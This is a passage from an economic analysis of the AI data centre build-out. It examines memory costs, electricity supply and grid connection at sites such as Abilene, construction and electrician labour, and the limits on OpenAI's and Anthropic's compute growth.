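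A price increase of that size could make the hyperscalers' capex growth overstate how much they are building. Suppose memory made up 10 percent of the cost of a data centre before the shortage, and its price quadrupled while nothing else changed. The same data centre would cost 30 percent more, so a 98 percent increase in capex would buy only 52 percent more data centres. The effect in 2026 is probably smaller because many large buyers had fixed prices in advance, but those agreements will expire.

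The effect on phone buyers is harsher. Based on IDC's figures, they will spend about 11 percent more on smartphones in total in 2026 but buy 14 percent fewer of them.

Higher prices put less strain on the wider economy than the same spending on new factories would. When a hyperscaler pays four times as much for a memory chip, it needs more financing, but nobody has to pour more concrete or train more technicians. The extra money goes to the memory makers, which can use it to build plants or pay it out to shareholders. If the new plants open on time and prices fall, AI spending could drop as a share of GDP while chip deliveries keep rising.

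## The Abilene campus and the supply of electric power

TSMC inspects its customers' power supplies because a chip generates no revenue until a data centre can run it. One of the largest new American sites is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe is developing the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The campus, the first in OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme, should draw 1.2 GW at full load, as much as about 313,000 typical family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

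### How Abilene got its power

Builders began clearing the land at the end of May 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate when each of the eight buildings began running.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 103 | 127,000 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 206 | 255,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | 412 | 509,000 |
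| September 2026 | 6 | 618 | 764,000 |
| November 2026 | 8 | 824 | 1,019,000 |

IT power is what the chips and other computing equipment use. The rest of the 1.2 GW covers cooling, electrical losses and a margin for hot days. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six buildings. The date for the last two is estimated from how long the earlier ones took.

The first building took 16 months and the whole campus about 29. The site had a head start because a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and enlarged in 2024, could supply the first two buildings. A second substation, rated at 1 GW, did not look complete until July 2026. The campus also has its own gas turbine plant, which looked complete by March, and Epoch AI reports that the campus runs on a mix of on-site gas and grid power. OpenAI once planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but moved the additional capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft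 took the adjacent 900 MW site.

Elon Musk's company xAI was faster still in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it took 122 days to build the first version of its Colossus data centre in an existing factory. Colossus started up in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, slightly fewer than in one Abilene building. The grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW at first, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. The 122 days therefore did not include the wait for a full grid connection.

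### From connection request to working supply

A developer first asks the utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers add the campus to a computer model of the grid and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrading it, and the developer decides whether to go on. In a further study, engineers work out how to connect the site physically. Once the developer signs an agreement, the utility builds the upgrades. The site also needs a substation, where transformers reduce the transmission line's voltage to a level the buildings can use. The region needs enough power plants to meet the extra demand, and new plants must go through a similar connection process.

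The published waiting times are mostly for power plants. According to Works in Progress, the median plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Reaching a signed agreement took 34 months. Data centres have a separate queue, so these figures are only a rough guide to their wait.

Much of the delay comes from projects that nobody will build. Filing a request to connect to the grid costs little, so developers file for several sites at once, and they have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, the upgrades it would have paid for disappear from the model, and engineers may have to redo the studies of projects behind it in the queue. Grid operators now study projects in groups, which reduces the repeated work, but the backlog has kept growing.

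Equipment is also slow to arrive. The International Energy Agency (IEA) said early in 2025 that buyers waited up to four years for a large transformer. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large gas turbines, ended 2025 with orders and reservations for about 80 GW and planned to produce about 20 GW a year, so a new customer would wait roughly four years. Orrerie's *The Power Bill*, a less authoritative source, puts the wait at about three years.

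| Step | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| First building at Abilene | 16 months |
| Power plant's connection request to signed agreement | 34 months |
| Large gas turbine | 3 to 4 years |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years |
| Power plant's whole wait for a connection | 55 months |

Connecting to the grid is usually the slowest step if it requires major upgrades. The delay also depends on when the developer orders equipment. If the developer waits 34 months for a signed agreement and then orders a transformer that takes 48 months, the campus has no power for almost seven years. If the developer orders the transformer on the first day, it arrives after four years, but the developer has to commit money before knowing whether the campus can connect.

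Developers can avoid the queue for large turbines by using smaller machines. In November 2026 Texas allowed the power company VoltaGrid to install 620 gas engines of about 4 MW each, with a total capacity of 2,582 MW, at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene (Thomas 2026, *Cleanview Newsletter*). Hundreds of engines take more work to maintain than a few large turbines and generally burn more fuel for the same electricity, but factories that aren't involved in making large turbines can supply them.

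### A fast-growing user on a slow-growing grid

American electricity use was almost flat from 2005 to 2023, so utilities, equipment makers and regulators had little practice in expanding. Over a much shorter period, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The power capacity of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Power grows more slowly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The ratio of the two rates implies that efficiency improves by about 43 percent a year, close to the roughly 40 percent that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives for AI hardware.

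The site with the most IT power is now Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with 1,246 MW (Epoch AI). If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 80 GW by the end of 2031, close to the record demand of 85.9 GW on ERCOT, the grid that supplies most of Texas. Long before then, developers will have to spread their computing over many sites or let the largest site grow more slowly.

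Total power demand from AI data centres is growing more slowly than demand at the largest site. AI data centres worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the IEA forecast that their power demand would double by 2030, adding about as much as Great Britain uses (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). Doubling in four or five years is growth of 15 to 19 percent a year. Epoch AI and an energy research institute had earlier projected 100 GW worldwide in 2030, or growth of 27 percent a year from the 2025 level.

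Forecasts for the United States also vary widely. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, data centres used 4.4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in 2024 that they would use 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that American AI alone would need at least 50 GW by 2028. BloombergNEF's more recent forecast of 118 GW by 2030 for all American data centres is consistent with fast growth.

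Even 12 percent would expand the whole grid only modestly. If all other use stayed flat, total use would grow only 1.7 percent a year between 2023 and 2028. Electricity use grew 5 percent a year or more at times between the 1950s and the 1970s, as households bought refrigerators and air conditioners. McKinsey's *Powering AI* describes a much faster build-out, in which new data centres need almost 30 GW a year. The 183 GW projection for 2025 to 2032 averages 23 GW a year. American electricity use averages a little under 500 GW, so 30 GW running constantly would add about 6 percent a year, slightly more than during the earlier rapid growth.

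The United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage in 2025, while China added 434 GW of wind and solar power alone, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The two totals cover different kinds of equipment, and both measure maximum output. If the Chinese plants run at 15 percent of their maximum, they supply an average of about 65 GW. The American total includes batteries, which generate no power, so a reasonable guess for its average output is 20 percent of the maximum, or about 11 GW. That is well short of 30 GW a year, though existing American plants could also run for more hours.

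National totals don't show local power shortages. S&P Global counts about 85 GW of data centre requests expected by 2030 and finds a national shortfall in generating capacity of only 15 GW. But much of the planned demand is on crowded grids such as PJM, which covers an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. Spare power plants elsewhere are little help without lines to carry their output.

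### Whether power limits the build-out

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. By contrast, visitors to Chinese AI companies in 2025 found that people there considered power a solved problem, according to Fortune (2025).

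Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, because electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost and a developer can therefore afford to pay far more than other users to get it quickly. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost breakdown, scaled to 1 GW, can be used to test this argument. The last two rows are rough estimates of the cost of adding an independent supply.

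| Item for a 1 GW campus | Cost, $ billion | % of original campus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 28 | 68 |
| Buildings and cooling | 11 | 27 |
| Power infrastructure | 2 | 5 |
| Additional gas plant | 2.5 | 6 |
| Or additional solar panels and batteries | 8.2 | 20 |

The gas estimate assumes $2,500 per kilowatt for a complete plant, about four times what Orrerie gives for the turbine alone. Adding a third more capacity as backup would bring the plant's cost to about 8 percent of the cost of the campus. The solar estimate assumes 5 gigawatts of panels at $1 a watt and 16 gigawatt-hours of batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour. That is enough to get through an ordinary night but not a week of cloud, and the panels would cover more than 100 square kilometres.

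Running costs support the same conclusion. To return 10 percent a year, assuming the same asset lives as before, the $41 billion campus has to earn about $8.8 billion a year before paying for electricity. A gigawatt used constantly for a year is 8.76 million megawatt-hours.

| Electricity price per megawatt-hour | Yearly bill, $ billion | % of total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.4 | 5 |
| $100 | 0.9 | 9 |
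| $200 | 1.8 | 17 |

Doubling the price of electricity from $50 to $100 therefore raises the cost of computing by only about 5 percent. An aluminium smelter or a household would find the same increase much harder to bear. Delay costs a data centre far more than the higher price does. If the chips are already installed, the campus forgoes about $0.7 billion for every month without power, so a $2.5 billion gas plant pays for itself if it lets the campus open four months earlier.

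A developer can also offer to use less power when the grid is busiest. Grid operators build for peaks that last a few hours a year. According to Works in Progress, 42 percent of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024. A campus that shut down for the busiest 1 percent of hours would lose 88 hours of computing a year, worth about $90 million. Owning a gas plant to cover those hours would cost roughly $265 million a year. According to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, advisers to the US Department of Energy found that data centre operators could move some AI work between regions with little effect on users but would still need a reliable power supply.

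The cost argument is strong for one campus and weaker for the whole industry. A developer that pays double for a turbine moves ahead of other buyers in the queue, but the factory makes no more turbines that year. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 GW of gas capacity that data centres plan to build for themselves, almost nine years of GE Vernova's planned production. Other manufacturers, small engines and cancelled projects all reduce the shortage, but high prices can't add much more equipment until manufacturers have expanded their factories.

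China's experience also counts against the view that power is the main limit. China has plenty of electricity but far fewer advanced chips, and Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The chip shortage gives American power suppliers some time too. If annual production of AI compute grows 63 to 90 percent, as roughly estimated from TSMC's factories, and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the power needed for each year's new chips grows only 16 to 36 percent. At Abilene, the power was ready at about the same time as the buildings. For the next year or two, electricity is more likely to affect where companies build, or to delay individual sites, than to limit the world's total compute. Towards 2030, electricity could become a tighter limit than chip supply if chip makers open their new plants on time and grid equipment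 remains scarce.

### Federal reform, household bills and local opposition

On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. According to FERC, its orders require the operators to address how they study requests, who pays for new lines, how to treat a campus with its own power plant, what service to offer users who can cut demand, and how to study generators built near large users. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports, in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, that many had expected a single detailed rule for everyone. ERCOT is not one of the six operators, so the orders do not apply to Abilene.

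The reform has been slow to produce new rules. In October FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large users during shortages if they had not brought matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Grid operators filed their proposals in mid-November. PJM wants to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves this, utilities will still have to obtain transformers and build the upgrades.

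*FERC acts to force US markets to protect electricity ratepayers* (Tamborrino and Kirkland, 2026) reports that FERC also wants to stop utilities and AI companies from passing infrastructure costs on to ordinary customers. Whether a data centre raises other people's bills depends on how much new equipment it needs. If a utility has $1 billion of yearly fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data centre then buys another 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it adds $300 million of yearly fixed costs, the charge falls to 8.7 cents for everyone. If it adds $800 million, the charge rises to 12 cents, unless the data centre pays the difference. If the data centre closes early, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment they don't need.

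Electricity suppliers in PJM have already had to pay more to ensure that enough power plants will be available. The cost set at auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year, an increase of roughly $190 for each of the approximately 67 million people the grid serves, although businesses pay part of it directly. Delays in connecting new power plants contributed to the increase, as did data centres. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had waited five years or more to connect, and the auction would have cost 63 percent less if PJM had connected 30 percent of them.

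Public opinion has turned against data centres. Gallup found in March 2026 that 71 percent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. The share who told Pew that data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 percent in January to 54 percent in the summer. New York's governor issued an order on very large data centres in July, and the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club are suing to stop a 500 MW project in the state (AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers*).

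Texas has been one of the easiest states to build in, but it too restricted new approvals in 2026. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reported a moratorium on data centre approvals when companies already had almost $90 billion of construction under way in the state. Officials also stopped issuing permits for data centres' gas plants for two months. When they resumed in November, they approved about 5 GW within a week, bringing the total for on-site gas to about 26 GW. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said during the campaign that she would pause all data centre permits until the state had new safeguards. Such a pause could block the on-site gas plants that developers use to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

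## Electricians, builders and chip-plant workers

Even with chips, permits and a power supply, a data centre needs people to build it. American construction companies employed 8.37 million people in October 2026, 1.5 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The average working week lengthened from 38.9 to 39.4 hours, so total hours rose 2.8 percent. By comparison, the hyperscalers' capital spending is forecast to grow 98 percent in 2026.

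### Jobs, pay and vacancies

Average construction pay rose 4.7 percent over the year to $42.03 an hour, while pay across the private sector rose 3.1 percent. Phillips (2026), in *Construction’s labor market turnover sped up in October*, reports 259,000 vacancies at the end of October. That was 32 percent more than a year earlier but only 3 percent of construction jobs.

Construction workers have become more willing to quit, and their employers are more reluctant to lay them off. Nearly 200,000 quit in September, the most in over three years (Phillips, *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September*, 2026). Construction layoffs in August were the lowest since 2000 (Phillips, *Construction layoffs hit lowest level since 2000*, 2026). Construction added 8,000 jobs in November, according to the Associated General Contractors, a trade association, while the economy as a whole lost 6,000 (Scripps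 News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

Trade associations describe a much larger shortage. Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the industry needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and would need 456,000 in 2027, according to the trade site Construction Owners. Construction companies added only 124,000 workers in the year to October, yet they kept building. The estimate appears to be based on spending forecasts rather than counts of unfilled jobs.

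Associated General Contractors' *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) found that 88 percent of firms with openings for manual workers thought the jobs were at least as hard to fill as a year earlier, though only 50 percent thought they were harder. The share of firms blaming labour shortages for delays fell from 45 percent in 2025 to 42 percent. Both associations represent employers, and Associated General Contractors is asking Congress for training money and a special visa for construction workers, so they have an interest in describing the shortage as severe. Even so, the survey suggests that a long-standing hiring difficulty eased slightly while data centre construction boomed.

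Immigration enforcement has made hiring harder. In July 2025, half the workers on a recreation centre in Mobile, Alabama, stayed away after a raid on a site in Florida, nearly 230 miles away. Rogelberg (2026) reports that the superintendent expected a three-week delay. In the 2026 survey, 29 percent of firms reported that enforcement had affected them in the previous six months, including 16 percent whose subcontractors had lost workers. Nobody knows how many workers the industry has lost, because the official employment surveys do not record legal status. The crackdown also reduces the number of new arrivals, a traditional source of construction workers, according to Fortune (2026).

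### How many workers the build-out needs

The 183 GW projection implies building 23 GW a year. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a data centre without its computing equipment at about $11 million per megawatt, so 23 GW would cost $253 billion a year. Associated Builders and Contractors equates $86 billion of data centre construction with 296,700 jobs, or about $290,000 per worker. At that rate, the build-out would need about 870,000 workers, or 10 percent of construction employment.

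Total American construction spending is roughly $2.2 trillion a year, which gives a similar figure of about $260,000 per construction employee. But data centres probably need fewer builders per dollar than most projects, because much of the $11 million buys generators, switchgear and cooling machines made by factory workers.

Counting people on site avoids this problem. Suppose a 1 GW campus employs an average of 5,000 people on site for two and a half years. Developers have described crews of roughly that size at their largest sites, and Abilene took about that long. Each gigawatt then requires 12,500 worker-years, and building 23 GW a year requires about 290,000 workers.

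Electricians make up about 7 percent of construction employees, but data centres need a much larger share. *Electrician Career Guide 2026*, from a trade-school website, credits Fortune with an estimate that electrical work accounts for 45 to 70 percent of data centre construction costs. The source is weak, and the costs include expensive equipment as well as labour. The table deliberately assumes a high share of electricians, 45 percent of the workers. It compares the resulting number with the 599,700 electricians who worked in construction in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction*.

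| For 23 GW a year | Estimate from spending | Estimate from people on site |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 870,000 | 290,000 |
| % of construction employment | 10 | 3 |
| Increase from 2026 | 575,000 | 110,000 |
| Electricians, at 45% of workers | 390,000 | 130,000 |
| % of construction's electricians | 65 | 22 |

The increase in the second column starts from the 36 GW that Van Nieuwerburgh found under construction in March, which would occupy about 180,000 people. At the recent pace of hiring, construction companies could supply the additional 110,000 in about one year. Under the spending estimate, they would need almost five years.

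Electricians are the tighter constraint in both columns. Even if they make up 25 percent of the workers building data centres instead of 45 percent, data centres would need 36 percent of construction's electricians in one column and 12 percent in the other. Both are still larger shares than for builders in general.

Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) forecasts much less construction, with data centres reaching 4.5 percent of the American total in 2030. At today's total construction spending, that share is about $100 billion, enough to employ some 340,000 people by the spending method.

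### Training an electrician

Most electricians learn through an apprenticeship of four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Extra apprentices hired in 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032. They would be useful on site well before then, but qualified electricians would have to spend time supervising them.

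Many recruits only replace people who leave. The Bureau projects that each year until 2035 there will be 72,700 openings for electricians but only about 7,600 additional jobs. Roughly nine in ten openings therefore come from electricians retiring or changing occupation. Contractors also worry about losing experienced managers. Facilities Dive quotes a complaint that senior leaders "continue to retire" without replacements.

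High pay could attract more people than projected. The median electrician earned $63,190 in May 2025, 24 percent more than the median American worker. The career guide mentions young data centre electricians earning $240,000 to $280,000. Those jobs must be exceptional, probably with a lot of overtime, since only a tenth of electricians earned more than $108,510.

### TSMC in Arizona

Chip plants need some skills that even experienced builders lack. Their pipes carry extremely pure gases and chemicals, and a little dirt from a bad weld can ruin wafers. Technicians also have to install and adjust hundreds of delicate machines in almost dust-free rooms.

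TSMC started building its first Arizona plant in 2021 and planned to begin production in 2024. In July 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that the company could not find enough workers with the expertise to install the equipment. He postponed production to 2025 and said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local workers. Intel was building two plants nearby, which added to the competition for workers.

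Arizona's construction unions disputed this explanation, blaming poor management instead, and opposed visas for about 500 Taiwanese workers. TSMC and the unions reached an agreement on training and staffing in December 2023. Liu's account may well have been partly right, but TSMC had a reason to blame the labour market for its missed deadline.

The plant began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than Liu had predicted. TSMC said its yield, the share of chips that work, was comparable to that of its plants in Taiwan. About half of the plant's roughly 2,200 employees that year had come from Taiwan. The shortage therefore delayed TSMC by months rather than years, because the company could bring in people who already knew the work.

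Sending engineers from Taiwan is harder to repeat on a larger scale, because TSMC is expanding there too and an engineer who moves to Arizona can't start up a plant at home. The second Arizona plant should be a better test of whether Americans trained at the first can take over. TSMC once planned to open it in 2026 and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, though Liu also linked its timing to customer demand and government subsidies.

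### Where more workers can come from

Raising pay is the quickest way for a contractor to find workers. In the Associated General Contractors' survey, 55 percent of firms had raised base pay for manual workers by more than the year before. Contractors at remote sites can also pay for travel and lodging to bring in crews from other states. Travelling crews suit data centres because most of the work at each site is temporary, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) points out, and a crew can move to the next campus when it finishes. How many workers the industry needs depends on how much it builds each year, so building a steady 23 GW a year would not require a growing workforce.

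Electricians who wire homes and offices already know much of what data-centre work requires, but they have to learn to work with larger electrical equipment. Newcomers with electrical experience from the armed forces or construction may qualify for a shorter apprenticeship. Contractors can divide up the work, as the wartime shipyards did, so that beginners pull cable and mount racks while licensed electricians make and test the connections.

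Factories can assemble whole electrical rooms and cooling units and ship them to the site. If this moved 30 percent of the work hours off site, the same on-site crew could build 43 percent more capacity. The factories would need workers too, but they could train people for a narrower set of tasks and would not have to be near the campus. Employment in electrical equipment and appliance manufacturing grew 4.3 percent in the year to October, which is consistent with such a shift, though orders for grid equipment could also explain it.

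So far, better methods have not made construction as a whole more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly figures imply that output per hour was about 6 percent lower in 2024 than in 2020. Robots may eventually help, though robots able to wire a building would also change much of the economy outside construction. Of the surveyed firms, 51 percent expect AI and robotics to have a positive effect within five years. But the firms expect AI to matter most in estimating costs, reviewing documents and scheduling, and help with those tasks would not relieve a shortage of electricians.

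### Whether data centres draw workers from other building

Employment has shifted from housing to other construction. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' October figures. Specialty trades include electricians, plumbers and roofers.

| Type of construction employer | Change in jobs over the year | Change, % |
|---|---|---|
| Residential building | −4,400 | −0.5 |
| Residential specialty trades | −35,800 | −1.5 |
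| Nonresidential building | +34,300 | +3.7 |
| Nonresidential specialty trades | +101,100 | +3.6 |
| Heavy and civil engineering | +29,200 | +2.5 |

Housing construction lost about 40,000 jobs, while the rest of construction gained about 165,000. Even if everyone who left housing had moved to other construction, they would have filled less than a quarter of the new jobs. Data centres probably account for only part of the gain, because the rest of construction also includes factories, hospitals and roads.

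The survey is more direct evidence of competition for workers. Among firms that reported on the effects of data centre projects, 58 percent said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, 49 percent cited pressure on wages and 30 percent cited higher turnover. Fortune reports that data centres are often more profitable for builders than other work, so contractors have a reason to assign their best crews to data centre projects.

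Losing workers to data centres does not seem to be the main reason that other projects stop. In the survey, 55 percent of firms had seen at least one other project cancelled, postponed or scaled back in six months. The most common reasons were rising costs (34 percent of firms) and financing (27 percent). Higher wages may account for some of the rising costs. The National Association of Home Builders (2026) says construction vacancies began to decline after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates and home building weakened. If housing was already shrinking because of interest rates, data centres may have hired workers who would otherwise have been unemployed.

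Houston gained the most construction jobs of any metropolitan area over the year and Atlanta lost the most, according to Associated General Contractors' *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Atlanta is one of the country's largest data centre markets, so a local data centre boom need not use up the supply of builders.

### Higher costs or a hard limit

Firms in the survey blamed labour shortages for delays more often than any other cause, followed by electrical equipment at 29 percent. But the survey counts firms with delays and does not measure how long each delay lasted. A missing crew may hold up a project for weeks, while a large transformer can take four years to arrive.

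Developers can afford to pay much more for labour. At October's average weekly earnings, a construction worker makes about $86,000 a year, or perhaps $120,000 with benefits. At that rate, the 12,500 years of work in a 1 GW campus cost $1.5 billion, about 4 percent of the campus's $41 billion total. Doubling pay would add 4 percent to the total, or 11 percent if each gigawatt took 38,000 years of work, as the spending estimate implies. As with electricity, a developer would pay double for labour to open a few months earlier.

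Hurricane Harvey gives an idea of how much pay rises when a region suddenly needs more builders. *The Price of Disaster* (2025) compares Texas counties hit by the storm in 2017 with other counties. Construction pay in the damaged counties was about 7 percent higher after two quarters and stayed roughly 5 to 8 percent higher for two years. A rise of that size would add well under 1 percent to the cost of a data centre. Pay could rise more in an AI build-out, because several regions building at once would have more trouble attracting workers from elsewhere, and wiring a gigawatt campus takes more specialised skill than repairing houses.

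Paying more helps one developer get ahead of others but adds few qualified electricians in the first few years. Labour could therefore limit the national build-out if construction kept accelerating. Suppose the industry reaches 23 GW a year and needs 22 percent of construction's electricians, as in the lower estimate. If data-centre construction then grew 25 percent a year and the number of electricians grew 2 percent, data centres would need half of all construction electricians about four years later. Contractors could have trained more electricians by then, but only if they had hired apprentices before they needed them.

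## How long OpenAI and Anthropic can keep quadrupling their compute

Shortages of chips, power and electricians limit the industry, but one developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the company's computing power roughly quadrupled each year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

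### Who uses the world's AI compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips. They rent compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so outsiders have to estimate how much the two labs use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the power figures OpenAI disclosed and the assumption that its new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia had recently sold. A second method, which divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the rental price of chips, gives 1.64 million.

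The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its capacity figure of 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, but according to the memo it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity came online late in the year, or if the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's.

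| Developer | Compute used at end of 2025, thousand H100-equivalents | 90% range | % of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 6 |
| xAI | 615 | 551–700 | 4 |

The last column uses You's central estimate that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time. On that basis, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18 percent of them, within You's range of 15 to 20 percent. If chips take six months instead of three to go from sale to operation, only about 12 million were running, and the two companies had 24 percent.

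Much of the remaining compute runs advertising and recommendation systems, serves cloud customers, or trains and runs models for smaller developers. The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so OpenAI and Anthropic can grow largely by renting more of the compute their suppliers already have.

OpenAI and Anthropic can also rent a competitor's data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. It will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice its cloud bill for 2025. The deal gave Anthropic a lot of compute without requiring new chips, though You thinks the company may be paying well above the usual price. Hourly rents for AI chips had already risen about 30 percent in 2026 when You wrote in May, and the two companies' demand is a likely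 cause.

### From a fifth of the world's compute to most of it

In You's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their use every year while the world total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, to 27 percent after one year, 36 after two, 47 after three, 63 after four and 84 after five. Before the end of the sixth year, they would need more compute than exists.

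World capacity has since grown more slowly than in the illustration, increasing 2.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The next table applies the same arithmetic to the estimates for the end of 2025, and shows how much sooner OpenAI and Anthropic would run out of capacity to expand into if the other three large developers grew as fast as they do.

| Developers that quadruple their compute each year | Starting share, % | World growth of 3-fold a year | World growth of 2.6-fold a year |
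|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18 | Late 2031 | Late 2029 |
| All five | 38 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2028 |

These dates are when the developers would be using every AI chip in the world. Their growth would have to slow earlier, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from services that need some of those chips, and other customers have long contracts.

The two companies' compute has kept growing close to fourfold a year in 2026. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter. You cites forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. With 5.5 GW and a 40 percent gain in efficiency, OpenAI would have four times the compute it had a year earlier. OpenAI's memo gave a lower figure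 for Anthropic, 3 to 4 GW, which would still be about 3.5 times its earlier compute.

### What fourfold growth needs after that

Once the largest developers use nearly all the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For that total to keep quadrupling every year, yearly production has to quadruple too. If each dollar buys 30 percent more compute every year, the rate You assumes, spending has to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about 3.1, each year. If it buys 49 percent more, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the factor is about 2.7.

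The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027, as You does. That is a low starting point, since Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach $1 trillion in 2026. The shares are based on world output growing 5 percent a year in current dollars.

| Year | Spending if compute per dollar grows 30%, $ trillion | % of world output | Spending if it grows 49%, $ trillion | % of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
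| 2027 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2028 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 2029 | 9.5 | 7 | 7.2 | 6 |
| 2030 | 29 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

AI would cost about three-quarters of American GDP by 2030 in the first case and half in the second. The world might conceivably manage the 2028 figures, but the 2030 figures would require something like a wartime mobilisation of the whole world economy, unless AI had greatly raised economic growth by then.

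Compute has recently grown faster than this arithmetic implies. Hyperscaler capex rose about 70 percent in 2025, which with a 30 percent gain in compute per dollar should have raised purchases of compute 2.2-fold. Newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, by You's estimate. Part of the difference is timing, because price-performance improves in spurts. Epoch AI found it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Companies other than the hyperscalers also bought chips, and the hyperscalers probably spent a larger part of their capex on AI. Neither can add to growth forever. Even if compute outgrew spending every year by as much as it did in 2025, quadrupling would still require spending $16 trillion in 2030.

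If AI spending instead grew only 5 percent a year, in line with the economy, yearly production of compute would grow about 37 percent, assuming You's 30 percent improvement in compute per dollar. Growth in the total stock of compute would slow more gradually. If chips last five years and production had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would still grow about 80 percent in the first year after the slowdown, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. A developer that already used most of the world's compute would go from quadrupling its compute every year to less than doubling it.

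### Plans and contracts

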